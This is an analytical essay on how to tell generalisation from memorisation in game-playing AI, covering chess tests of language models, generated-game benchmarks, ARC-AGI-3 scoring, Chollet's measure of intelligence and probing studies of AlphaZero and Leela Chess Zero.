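Familiarity still seems to matter in positions without a check. In these positions, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate rose from 32.7% on random-play boards to 51.7% on assembled ones, and every other model's rate rose too. But the large differences in the table also partly reflect something other than generalisation.

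A reference agent trained on the same kind of positions as those in the test would help to separate novelty from difficulty. Researchers can make that comparison only with models they train themselves, so nobody outside OpenAI can make it with GPT-5. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) makes it with chess models. Some trained only on games without checks, others trained normally, and all of them faced the first check in the same 1,704 new games.

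### What more reasoning changes

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a higher reasoning setting lets it write more. Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's rate of illegal moves on the assembled positions from 65.0% to 12.4%, and eliminated illegal moves on the other two kinds of position. Its legal moves on the assembled positions lost an average of 186 centipawns, down from 537.

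Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, partly because the gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions widened. The widening depends on how they measure the gap. With illegal moves included, GPT-5's average losses were as follows.

| Reasoning | Common | Randomly assembled | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 56 | 838 | 15 | 782 |
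| Moderate | 9 | 287 | 31 | 278 |

The ratio doubled because the loss on common positions fell almost to zero, but the difference fell by nearly two-thirds. A player would care about the difference, since it is the number of extra centipawns lost per move when the position is unfamiliar.

They also argue that reasoning helped less per token (a word or piece of a word) on unfamiliar positions. The loss fell by 22.5% per 1,000 tokens on common positions and by 3.8% on assembled ones. The total reductions were much closer, at 77% and 65%. The rates differ mainly because GPT-5 wrote about 17,000 tokens for each assembled position and 3,400 for each common one. People would also need longer to study a strange board, so the lower rate doesn't show that the model was recalling answers instead of working them out.

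### Results for later models

The strongest setting in this study was GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, and newer models play much better chess. In December 2025, *LLM Chess* (2025) reported that, of more than 50 models, only the most powerful reasoning models could consistently beat a player that moved at random, even though all of them could ask for a list of legal moves. By November 2026, several models on the public leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* were rated above 2,000. The leaderboard uses complete games, and a model loses if it attempts two illegal moves on the same turn.

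| Model | Reasoning setting | Legal at first attempt | Rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 91.9% | 201 | 214 |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 100% | 1,085 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | High | 99.5% | 1,996 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Minimal | 92.4% | 328 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 99.8% | 2,243 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 93.4% | 7 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | 98.2% | 1,867 | 11 |

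Random play has a rating of 400 on this scale. Some of the ratings are based on very few games, and the 95% interval for Gemini 4 Carbon's rating runs from 2,038 to 2,449.

The highest-rated model without reasoning is GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from September 2023, which has a rating of 1,643 and makes legal moves 99.6% of the time. The ordinary GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Pleiss and colleagues tested, is at the bottom of the list with 47.8% legal moves. Models with almost the same name can therefore perform very differently, and comparing one model per generation may not represent the progress of the whole field.

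These games start from the normal position, so they do not replace a test on unfamiliar boards. GPT-5 at medium effort made no illegal moves in its 22 games, but at a similar setting it made illegal moves in 12.4% of the assembled positions. The scores of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 in ordinary games therefore do not show how well they would play from the assembled positions.

### A small network trained on puzzle answers

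High scores on chess puzzles don't require a large language model. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a network with 25 million parameters that reads text one character at a time, only on pairs of positions and best moves. Tang compared three versions of it with ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion parameters that other researchers had trained on games, puzzles and writing about chess. The test used 300 puzzles that require checkmate in one, two or three moves, containing 600 positions in total.

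| Network | Training positions | Correct moves | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, puzzles only | 13,341,057 | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT, computer games only | 54,681 | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| KinGPT, both | 13,395,738 | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| ChessGPT, base version | Large mixed collection | 27.9% | 83.7% |

Tang also compared the version of KinGPT trained on both sources with C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model trained on chess puzzles. KinGPT found the right first move in 70.3% of puzzles and C1-4B in 53.6%. The two models were tested on different samples of puzzles from the same 20 categories, because C1-4B's developers had not released their sample.

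Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high puzzle scores of chess language models. The result does show that a high puzzle score is poor evidence of a wider understanding of chess, since a network that can only solve puzzles scores higher. But Tang removed the exact test positions from KinGPT's training data, so the network could not simply look up answers and had to apply what it had learned to new positions. The new puzzles came from the same database and categories, so this tests generalisation within a familiar kind of problem.

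The failure of the version trained on computer games is harder to interpret. Its training data came from 1,050 games in which Stockfish played weaker settings of itself. Tang suggests that training on game positions may not easily produce skill at puzzles, but the puzzle version had 244 times as many positions. The games version also processed about 12 times as many characters per position, so it repeated the same examples far more often and had more opportunity to memorise them. It failed to make legal moves in most of the test positions, which suggests that it had not learned the basics of the game. A fair comparison would train a third network on 54,681 puzzles, to match the number of game positions.

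Beating these chess models also doesn't mean KinGPT would beat the best general models. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) tested leading models with high reasoning effort on 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 positions from human games, and C1-4B ranked far below them.

Tang's last experiment shows how much a score depends on the help a model receives. RedPajama, a general language model with 3 billion parameters, made legal moves in 19.3% of the positions and correct ones in 1.2%. Tang then allowed it ten attempts and used a chess program to reject each bad move and list the legal ones. With this help, it found a legal move in 95.3% of the positions and a correct one in 21.2%. The improvement doesn't require any skill at chess, because a position has about 30 legal moves on average, and guessing from the list nine or ten times would find a single correct move about a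 third of the time.

### Newly generated games

When a model's training data is unknown, it can also be tested on games that did not exist when it was trained. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write the rules and code for 1,000 two-player games. Automatic checks removed games that crashed, never ended or failed a test of whether the opponent was beatable, leaving 126. The collection, gg-bench, includes number, board and card games.

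For each game, the researchers trained an agent by self-play for a million steps. The agent also used a form of lookahead search during the test. The language model played 30 games against the agent and was given the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves.

| Model | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5% |
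| o3-mini | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.5% |
| o1 | 36.3% |

The last three are reasoning models, and they won more than three times as often as the others. Every model had a list of legal moves, so the results mostly reflect how well the models chose among them. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence of what language models can do now.

The win rates don't measure a generalisation gap, because there is no training game to compare them with. A model new to a game faced an opponent trained for a million steps, so a low win rate could reflect a poor understanding of the rules or a strong opponent. To show that the opponents were beatable, Verma and colleagues saved four versions of each agent during training and had every pair play six games. They kept a game only if one version won more than 80% of its games against another, and used the loser as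 the opponent. But with only six games per pair, such a result could easily occur by chance. If all four versions were equally strong and no games were drawn, at least one of the six pairs would finish 5–1 or 6–0 about three-quarters of the time.

A known strategy can also solve a new game. In Isolation, one of the generated games, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, and nobody may claim a square next to one already taken. A player with no legal move loses. The first player can always win by claiming the middle square and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves. This strategy works in many games, so a model whose training data described it could win Isolation without working out anything new. Verma and colleagues checked that the games' code was not too similar, but two games with different code can still share a strategy.

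### Held-out variants of generated games

*GameSmith* also uses a language model to write new games, but it checks them more strictly. A second model writes its own version of each game from the same description. The researchers reject duplicates and any game whose two versions ever produce different results from the same moves. Of 80 proposed games, 75 passed the first automatic tests but only 26 entered the collection. Verma and colleagues had compared rules and code by hand for ten games and found no serious errors, but a sample that small could easily miss some.

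Each of the 26 new games and three existing ones, including tic-tac-toe, has a family of variants. An encoding variant changes how the text describes the game, for example the symbols on a tic-tac-toe board, but not the game itself. A rule variant might forbid the centre square on the first move, and a size variant might use a 5×5 board.

The researchers measure how much a rule or size variant changes a game by playing the same random moves in both versions and counting how often the result differs. For the rule changes, the result differs 2% to 100% of the time. This measure is easy to compute, but a rule that rarely affects the result of random play could still change the best strategy.

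Encoding variants change how a game is described but not how difficult it is, so any loss of skill must come from the new description. Language models have trouble with such changes in chess. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested several models on pairs of positions that deserve the same score, and every model often gave the two positions scores that differed by more than three pawns.

*GameSmith* tested playing strength on 54 variants that were absent from training, with one encoding, one rule and one size variant from each of 18 families. It compared two models that started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model. One had trained on the three existing games and the other on the whole *GameSmith* collection. Both first imitated the play of a larger model and then improved by self-play. They played 40 games of each variant against a third model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the researchers grouped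 the games into best-of-three series. An illegal move or an answer that ran too long counted as a loss.

| Type of game | Series won after training on three games | Series won after training on the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Card games | 36.2% | 40.7% |
| Grid games | 18.4% | 40.6% |
| Negotiation games | 51.0% | 48.7% |
| All | 33.5% | 42.5% |

When the two models played each other, the one with broader training won 62.7% of the series. Its advantage came mainly from the grid games, where the other model lost a quarter of its games by choosing an occupied square or running out of space for its answer. Much of the difference was therefore in following the rules and the answer format, not in strategy. Most of the advantage also came from imitation, since the two models had already won 39.7% and 26.7% of their series before any self-play.

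The test was more familiar to the model with broader training, which had practised other variants of the same game families. Most of those families were new to the other model. The result shows that training on more games helps with new variants of those games, but not whether it helps with a new family. The two models also learned from self-play by different methods, so the number of games is not the only possible cause of the difference in their final scores.

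The published results group the variants by type of game rather than by type of change, so they don't show whether a new encoding, rule or size reduced performance the most. Scores for each type of change, alongside scores on the training variants, would show the generalisation gap, which most tests of language models don't report. *GameSmith* has the necessary games, and the researchers know which of them were used in each model's game training.

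## What a pass or a failure says about concepts and memorisation

Even an accurately measured generalisation gap doesn't show what an agent has learned. A claim about concepts also needs an argument linking it to the score. Tan and Motani, for example, argue that their agent had probably memorised, because it lost games at E5 which an agent that understood the block would have won.

The argument has four premises:

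1. The training and test versions share a concept.
2. An agent that has the concept would pass the test.
3. An agent that has only memorised would fail it.
4. Nothing else that affects the result differs between training and test.

A failure is evidence that an agent lacks the concept only if an agent with the concept would have passed, and a pass is evidence that it has the concept only if an agent that had memorised would have failed. Each of these assumptions is false in at least one real case.

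### Where the premises fail

Whether two versions of a game share a concept depends on how the researcher words the concept. In Hex, a bridge is a pair of stones of one colour with two empty cells between them, each touching both stones. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the bridge's owner can take the other and connect the stones. "A bridge guarantees a connection" is true in both Hex and misère Hex, but "a bridge helps its owner to win" is true only in Hex. The Hex network that lost all 300 games of misère Hex therefore assigned the wrong value to connections, but its losses don't show whether it recognised bridges.

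An agent can also have the concept and still fail, because winning takes other skills. The Brick Tic-Tac-Toe agent with three training squares lost 47 of its 490 games, while minimax lost none. This agent may have the concept of a block and sometimes fail to counter threats that don't involve the block, but a strict reading of Tan and Motani's argument implies that it lacks the concept.

The claim that a memorising agent would fail is doubtful at E5, where the moves that win at D4 can win again.

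The last premise can fail because of the testing software. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small single-player puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes to the software that connected its model GPT-5.6 Sol to the games. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long histories to fit its input. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings. Someone who saw only the leaderboard might have concluded that the model could not work out the game's rules.

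OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later measured a similar effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the same model, at the same reasoning effort, scored 54.8% with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests.

### Four agents that one test would misjudge

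Imagine four agents that train on Brick Tic-Tac-Toe with the block at D4 and then play one test at E5.

| What the agent has | Result at E5 | Usual verdict | A test that would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One memorised line of moves, which still wins | Pass | Learned the concept | Put the block on that line |
| The concept, but an input layer that garbles a block anywhere except D4 | Failure | Memorised | Allow a little practice at E5 |
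| An untrained network and a very deep search | Pass | Learned the concept | Switch off the search |
| A rule that covers blocks only on the nine central squares | Pass | Learned the concept | Put the block near the edge |

The usual verdict is wrong in each of these cases. The agent that misreads its input is the easiest to misjudge, because researchers are more likely to look for an explanation of a surprising success than of an expected failure. Further training in the changed environment helps to identify this agent, because one that only has to relearn how to read the block should recover much faster than a new agent learns the game.

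Bayes' rule shows how weak the evidence from a single test can be. Let h be the chance that an agent with the concept passes, and m the chance that an agent without it passes. A pass multiplies the odds that the agent has the concept by h / m, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − h) / (1 − m). Suppose the odds start even and h is 0.9, but m is 0.6 because agents without the concept can often pass by replaying moves or searching. A pass then raises the probability that the agent has the concept from 50% to only 60%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. If the experimenter switches off the search and puts the block in the way of the usual moves, m might fall to 0.1. With h unchanged, a pass would then raise the probability from 50% to 90%. These figures are invented, but they show why a test needs to be hard for agents without the concept in particular, rather than for all agents.

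### Partial regularities

The agent with a rule for the nine central squares has neither memorised its games nor understood blocks in general. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes a simple program that is equally hard to classify. It stores many situations with the right action for each, and in a new situation it copies the action from the most similar stored one. This is more than rote replay, because the program can act well in situations it has never met. But how far it generalises depends entirely on how it measures similarity, and more data only fills in the gaps between the stored examples. Chollet points out that such a program could master any video game for which its developers can generate unlimited training data.

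If this program had stored games with the block at D4, it would treat a position with the block at E5 as nearly identical, because only two squares differ. It would copy the old move, which would often be good but would sometimes run into the block. Across all 49 squares, it would get an intermediate score, as Tan and Motani's agents did.

What an agent knows about blocks can fall anywhere along a scale:

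- a particular list of moves wins
- D4 is closed, and so is every line through it
- a block in or near the centre closes its square and the lines through it
- a block on any square does so
- any unusable square does so, even if there are several of them.

From the second onwards, each rule covers more boards than the one before. Asking how far the test can move away from training before the agent fails, and in which direction, is therefore more informative than asking whether the agent memorised or understood, which leaves no room for the rules in between. Chollet similarly distinguishes degrees of generalisation. In his terms, a program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possibility doesn't generalise at all, because nothing in the game is new to it. The next level is local generalisation, which means coping with new examples of a familiar kind. Broad generalisation covers changes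 that the developers did not foresee, and extreme generalisation extends to entirely new kinds of task. A moved block calls only for local generalisation if the block also moved in training.

### Rules that fit the training data equally well

When a feature never varies in training, as with the block at D4, more than one rule fits the data, which is called underdetermination. In Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, suppose a rule specifies, for each of the 49 squares, whether a block there closes the lines through it. Training with the block at D4 settles the answer for that square and leaves the other 48 open. So 2^48 rules, or about 280 trillion, fit every training game, and only one of them treats all squares alike.

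Extra training squares hardly reduce this number. Counting reflected copies, the two-square agent had seen the block on three squares and the three-square agent on seven, which still leaves 2^46 and 2^42 rules respectively. Yet each extra training square raised the score over the whole board by roughly 30 percentage points. If every remaining rule were equally likely, all three agents would have a 50% chance of responding correctly to a block on an untried square. The data alone therefore can't explain the improvement. The learning method must have favoured rules that treat squares alike, probably in part because the network's early layers apply the same filters everywhere.

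Chollet makes the general point with the No Free Lunch theorem, under which any two optimisation methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. A method can beat chance on new cases only if its built-in assumptions suit the problems it meets. A test on a feature that never varied in training measures those assumptions at least as much as learning. The 0–100 result at E5 shows that one network's assumptions about unfamiliar blocks did not match the experimenters'.

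One reply is that people rely on assumptions too. Someone who had only ever played with the block at D4 would expect a block at E5 to work the same way, although they had never seen one there. This is reasonable, because objects usually behave the same wherever they are. A useful agent should make the same assumption, and one that fails the test because it doesn't has a real fault.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because assumptions that help with one problem can harm performance on another. Chollet cites research on people who had to find a short route through a set of points. They did very well when there were only a few points. When asked to find the longest route instead, they did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point left. This change of goal is much like the one from Hex to misère Hex. People's way of seeing the problem was suited to short routes, and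 it would be odd to conclude from their poor results that they had memorised their earlier routes.

The meaning of a failure therefore depends on the training. If the block moved around in training and the agent still fails on new squares, it did not learn something it could have learned from the data. If the block never moved, the agent lacks an assumption that the experimenter holds. The second kind of failure matters when choosing a learning method, but calling it memorisation is misleading.

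### Novelty for the agent and for its developer

An agent's assumptions may come from its developers, who may know what the test will be. Chollet therefore distinguishes system-centric generalisation, the ability to handle situations that are new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, where the situations are new to both the system and its developers.

Minimax had never played on most of the 49 boards in Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, but its programmers knew that the block would move and wrote a formula that allowed for it. E5 was also new to the two-square agent's network, but Tan and Motani added the second training square after seeing the first agent fail there. The network's success shows that varied training helps with a change the developers expect. It is no evidence that the agent would cope with one they had not thought of, such as a second block.

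Chollet argues that developers can give a program skill in a particular game by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, whereas a program may have had the knowledge built in or have played more games than any person could in a lifetime. This difference weakens Tan and Motani's comparison with a classroom exam, which works because a teacher knows roughly how much a pupil can have practised and remembered.

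Chollet's proposed remedy starts with an agent trained on some game X. An independent examiner then creates alternative games X₁ to Xₙ, which the developers do not see. The simplest program that plays X perfectly must not play any of these games perfectly, so new levels of X are not enough. The agent may practise each alternative game, and its score depends on how much practice it needs to reach a set level of skill, adjusted for how different the game is from X. Averaging the scores over many starting games gives a measure of general ability.

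One of his examples is Dota 2, a team video game with more than 100 characters. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, played the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but only in a version with 16 characters. The examiner could give such a program new characters and measure how quickly it learned to use them. Strong human players can do well with an unfamiliar character on the first attempt.

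Chollet's condition about the simplest program can hold alongside Irpan and Song's requirement that a single policy be optimal in every version. A short program that treats only D4 as closed can be perfect for the D4 game but fail the test, as Chollet requires, while a more general program that reads the block's position is perfect for all 49 games, as Irpan and Song require. Brick Tic-Tac-Toe at E5 may not meet Chollet's condition, because the old winning moves still work there.

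The proposal is hard to carry out exactly because no general procedure can find the simplest program that plays a game perfectly. Examiners therefore have to estimate how different each alternative game is. Chollet lists the lack of an exact measure of difference among the weaknesses of his benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

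### How a published test loses value

Once developers can see a test, they can train for it, even without copying the answers. The first two versions of ARC used private puzzles for official scoring. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version, explains that this was not enough because developers can generate enormous numbers of similar puzzles and train on those if the private puzzles closely resemble the public ones. It also describes signs that ARC data was well represented in a leading model, which drew correct inferences about the puzzles from the format of the number grids alone. The paper recommends private tests that differ in kind from anything published.

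ARC-AGI-3 follows Chollet's proposal in several ways. Some of its games are hidden, and the official score compares how many actions an agent and first-time human players take on each level. In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 99% on the public games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, while the best verified score on the hidden games was 7.78%. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol alone suggest an explanation for this gap other than memorisation of the public games.

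| Software | Games | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Hidden | 7.78% |
| Standard | Public | 13.33% |
| Zeng and colleagues' | Public | 95.35% |

The public games raised the score by less than 6 points when the software stayed the same, while changing the software raised it by 82 points on the same games. Zeng and colleagues' software has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan.

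Familiarity could still have helped. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), which used the 25 public games, warns that the newest models came out after the games did and may have seen them in training. Its researchers hid the games' names, but a model might still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves. They therefore treat their near-perfect scores as evidence about the public set only. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on hidden games in September, and it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Because those games were hidden, the result shows that current models can work out the rules of games like these.

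### Hex concepts inside AlphaZero

Researchers can also look for a concept inside the network. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that AlphaZero never trains on human games. Any human concept in its network must therefore have come from its own play, which makes AlphaZero a good subject for this kind of search.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues studied an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex on a 9×9 board. They define a concept as a useful pattern that generalises across board positions. By their definition, an agent must both recognise a concept and use it in play to understand it, so they tested for each separately. They chose nine patterns that Hex players teach to beginners or discuss in books, including the bridge.

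The recognition test used 2,500 boards for each concept. Some contained the pattern at a random place among random enemy stones. In the others, the pattern's stones were scattered, so that counting stones would not reveal the answer. A linear probe was then trained on each layer to predict whether the pattern was present.

A probe might succeed by picking up something that has little to do with Hex. As a control, the researchers moved every cell of the board to a random new place, using the same rearrangement for every board. The shuffled boards contain the same information, but the patterns no longer mean anything in the game. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real boards minus its accuracy on shuffled ones. The control was useful for two patterns that occur along the edges. Probes detected them easily, but did almost as well on the shuffled boards, perhaps because these patterns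 can take so few forms.

To test whether the agent uses a concept, the researchers built 100 boards per concept on which the agent wins if it plays the pattern correctly and loses otherwise. For the bridge, the opponent takes one of the two empty cells, and the agent must take the other. By the end of training, AlphaZero used all the patterns that help to connect stones, and probes showed that its network also encoded them.

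Play on the test boards began to improve about halfway through training, first with search and later in the network alone. Probe results improved later still. Lovering and colleagues infer that the agent first finds a concept through search, and its network then learns the concept by imitating the search. Partway through training, an agent can therefore pass a test because of its search while its network still lacks the concept, much like the imagined agent with an untrained network.

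The network also learned the layout of the board. Its first layer receives the cells as a list, so its design doesn't specify which cells touch. Late in training, the layer's weights were most similar for neighbouring cells. The agent must have learned this from its games, whereas a convolutional network has the layout built in.

AlphaZero did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whichever player fills them. At the end of training, it still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. It may recognise dead cells and play there anyway, because training rewards only the result, and a wasted move in a game that is already won doesn't change that. But probing also showed that this concept was less clearly encoded than most, so the network may represent it poorly.

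Lovering and colleagues call a pass necessary but not sufficient for having the concept. They acknowledge that an agent could pass all their tests for connecting patterns by following a single narrower rule, "interrupt the opponent's soon-to-be-winning chain." The agent's results differed slightly from pattern to pattern, which suggests that the patterns themselves matter too. The study also does not alter what the network encodes to see whether its moves change. A probe shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use it.

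### Solutions that a network finds and then discards

In chess, Sandmann and colleagues found that a network can use the right information and still play the wrong move. They passed the activity after each of the 15 layers of Leela Chess Zero's network directly to the output stage, to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In the 8,648 puzzles described earlier, a middle layer gave the solution but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

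One of the network's many layers might find the right move by chance, so the researchers checked whether the network was looking ahead. Using activation patching, they replaced its activity for one square at a time with activity from a slightly different position. Replacing the activity for the square where the solution's third move lands had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move. So the network had encoded a future move and was using it.

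The final layers overrode this result because they were biased towards safe play. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%. When the researchers shifted its internal activity away from safety and towards aggression, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The bias towards safety is therefore a likely cause of the errors, but the altered network wouldn't necessarily be stronger overall, because caution is usually sensible in chess.

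This is another case where an agent with the concept can fail the test. The network had computed the answer, but a test of its moves alone would have grouped it with networks that never did.

### Chess concepts after the back row is shuffled

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes for six concepts on standard chess positions, then tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960. One concept was the knight outpost, a square where a knight is hard to drive away.

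| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 | Probe trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |

These results come from the most accurate of Lomasov and colleagues' three types of probe. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. They report that accuracy falls by 10–20%, but across all the concepts and probes in their results, the fall ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, or at most 15% of the original accuracy.

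The conclusion also fails to separate the probe from the network. The probe is a second learner with its own training and test sets, and it may be the part that fails to generalise. The network could represent outposts just as clearly in Chess960 but in a slightly different direction of its internal activity, which the old probe would not detect. If so, a probe trained on Chess960 should do better, but the last column shows no consistent improvement. However, that probe had only 40 training positions per concept, so its low accuracy may be due to a lack of data. The experiment therefore can't show whether the network no longer represents the concept or the probe fails to detect it.

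Accuracy also fell with depth, from as much as 85% in the early layers to between 50% and 65% in layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drift towards an alien way of thinking. A simpler explanation is that the six chess concepts are mostly long-term, and a layer close to the output may need to keep only what determines the next move. This fits the Hex study, where long-term patterns were clearest in the middle layers and patterns that decide the game immediately were clearest in the last ones.

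Other researchers have checked more directly whether a component of a network matches a concept. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) splits a network's activity into many features and compares each with a written rule about the position. Precision is the share of a feature's activations in which the rule holds, and recall is the share of positions satisfying the rule that activate the feature. Comparing the two can reveal that a feature captures only part of a concept. In Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, a feature that recognised closed lines only near the centre would have high precision and low recall over all 49 boards.

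### Tests that would justify the word "concept"

Lovering and colleagues tested whether a network recognised and used concepts, but did not intervene in the network. Sandmann and colleagues did intervene, but kept the rules unchanged. Lomasov and colleagues changed the starting position, but did not link the probes to the network's moves. A convincing case that a network has learned a concept would combine all three approaches, and Brick Tic-Tac-Toe is small enough for such a test.

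The experimenter would write down the concept and the narrower rules that could imitate it, then choose positions where the concept and those rules lead to different moves. Suppose O has pairs at B3–B4 and F3–F4, and X is to move. On one board, X has a blocking piece at B5, so the row B pair can't grow into three pieces with both ends open. The row F pair can, so X has to play F2 or F5 to stop it. On a second board with the same pieces, the blocking piece is at F5 instead, and X has to play B2 or B5. The experimenter would place X's other pieces so that the right reply stops O and X has no quicker threat of its own.

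An agent that ignores the block will give the same reply on both boards and quickly lose on at least one. An agent whose rule covers only the nine central squares will do the same, because B5 and F5 are outside them. With the search switched off, the agent can't find the answer by looking ahead. It could hardly pass many such pairs by replaying moves if the blocks were on squares where none had appeared in training. The block should have moved around in training so that the agent could learn the rule from its games, and someone other than the developers should choose the test squares. If the agent fails, a short period of practice would show whether it was only misreading the input.

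The same pairs of boards can then be used to study the network's internal activity. A probe trained to detect closed lines on the training squares should also work on the test squares, and should do much better on real boards than on shuffled ones. The experimenter would then take the activity that encodes the block's position on the second board and copy it into the network while it evaluates the first. If the network's reply changes from row F to row B, it is using the block's position to choose its move. Copying other activity of a similar size should not have this effect. Repeating the tests on networks from several training runs would show whether the result holds for the method in general or only for one network.

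Someone who only needs an agent that plays well on these boards could reasonably stop after testing its moves. The internal evidence matters for positions that nobody has tested, because a network that applies one rule everywhere is less likely to have a hidden weakness than one that combines many narrow rules. Even with that evidence, a claim that the agent has learned a concept should state its limits. An agent that passed every one of these tests would have the concept of a single block on a 7×7 board, but it would take a new test to find out whether it could handle two blocks.
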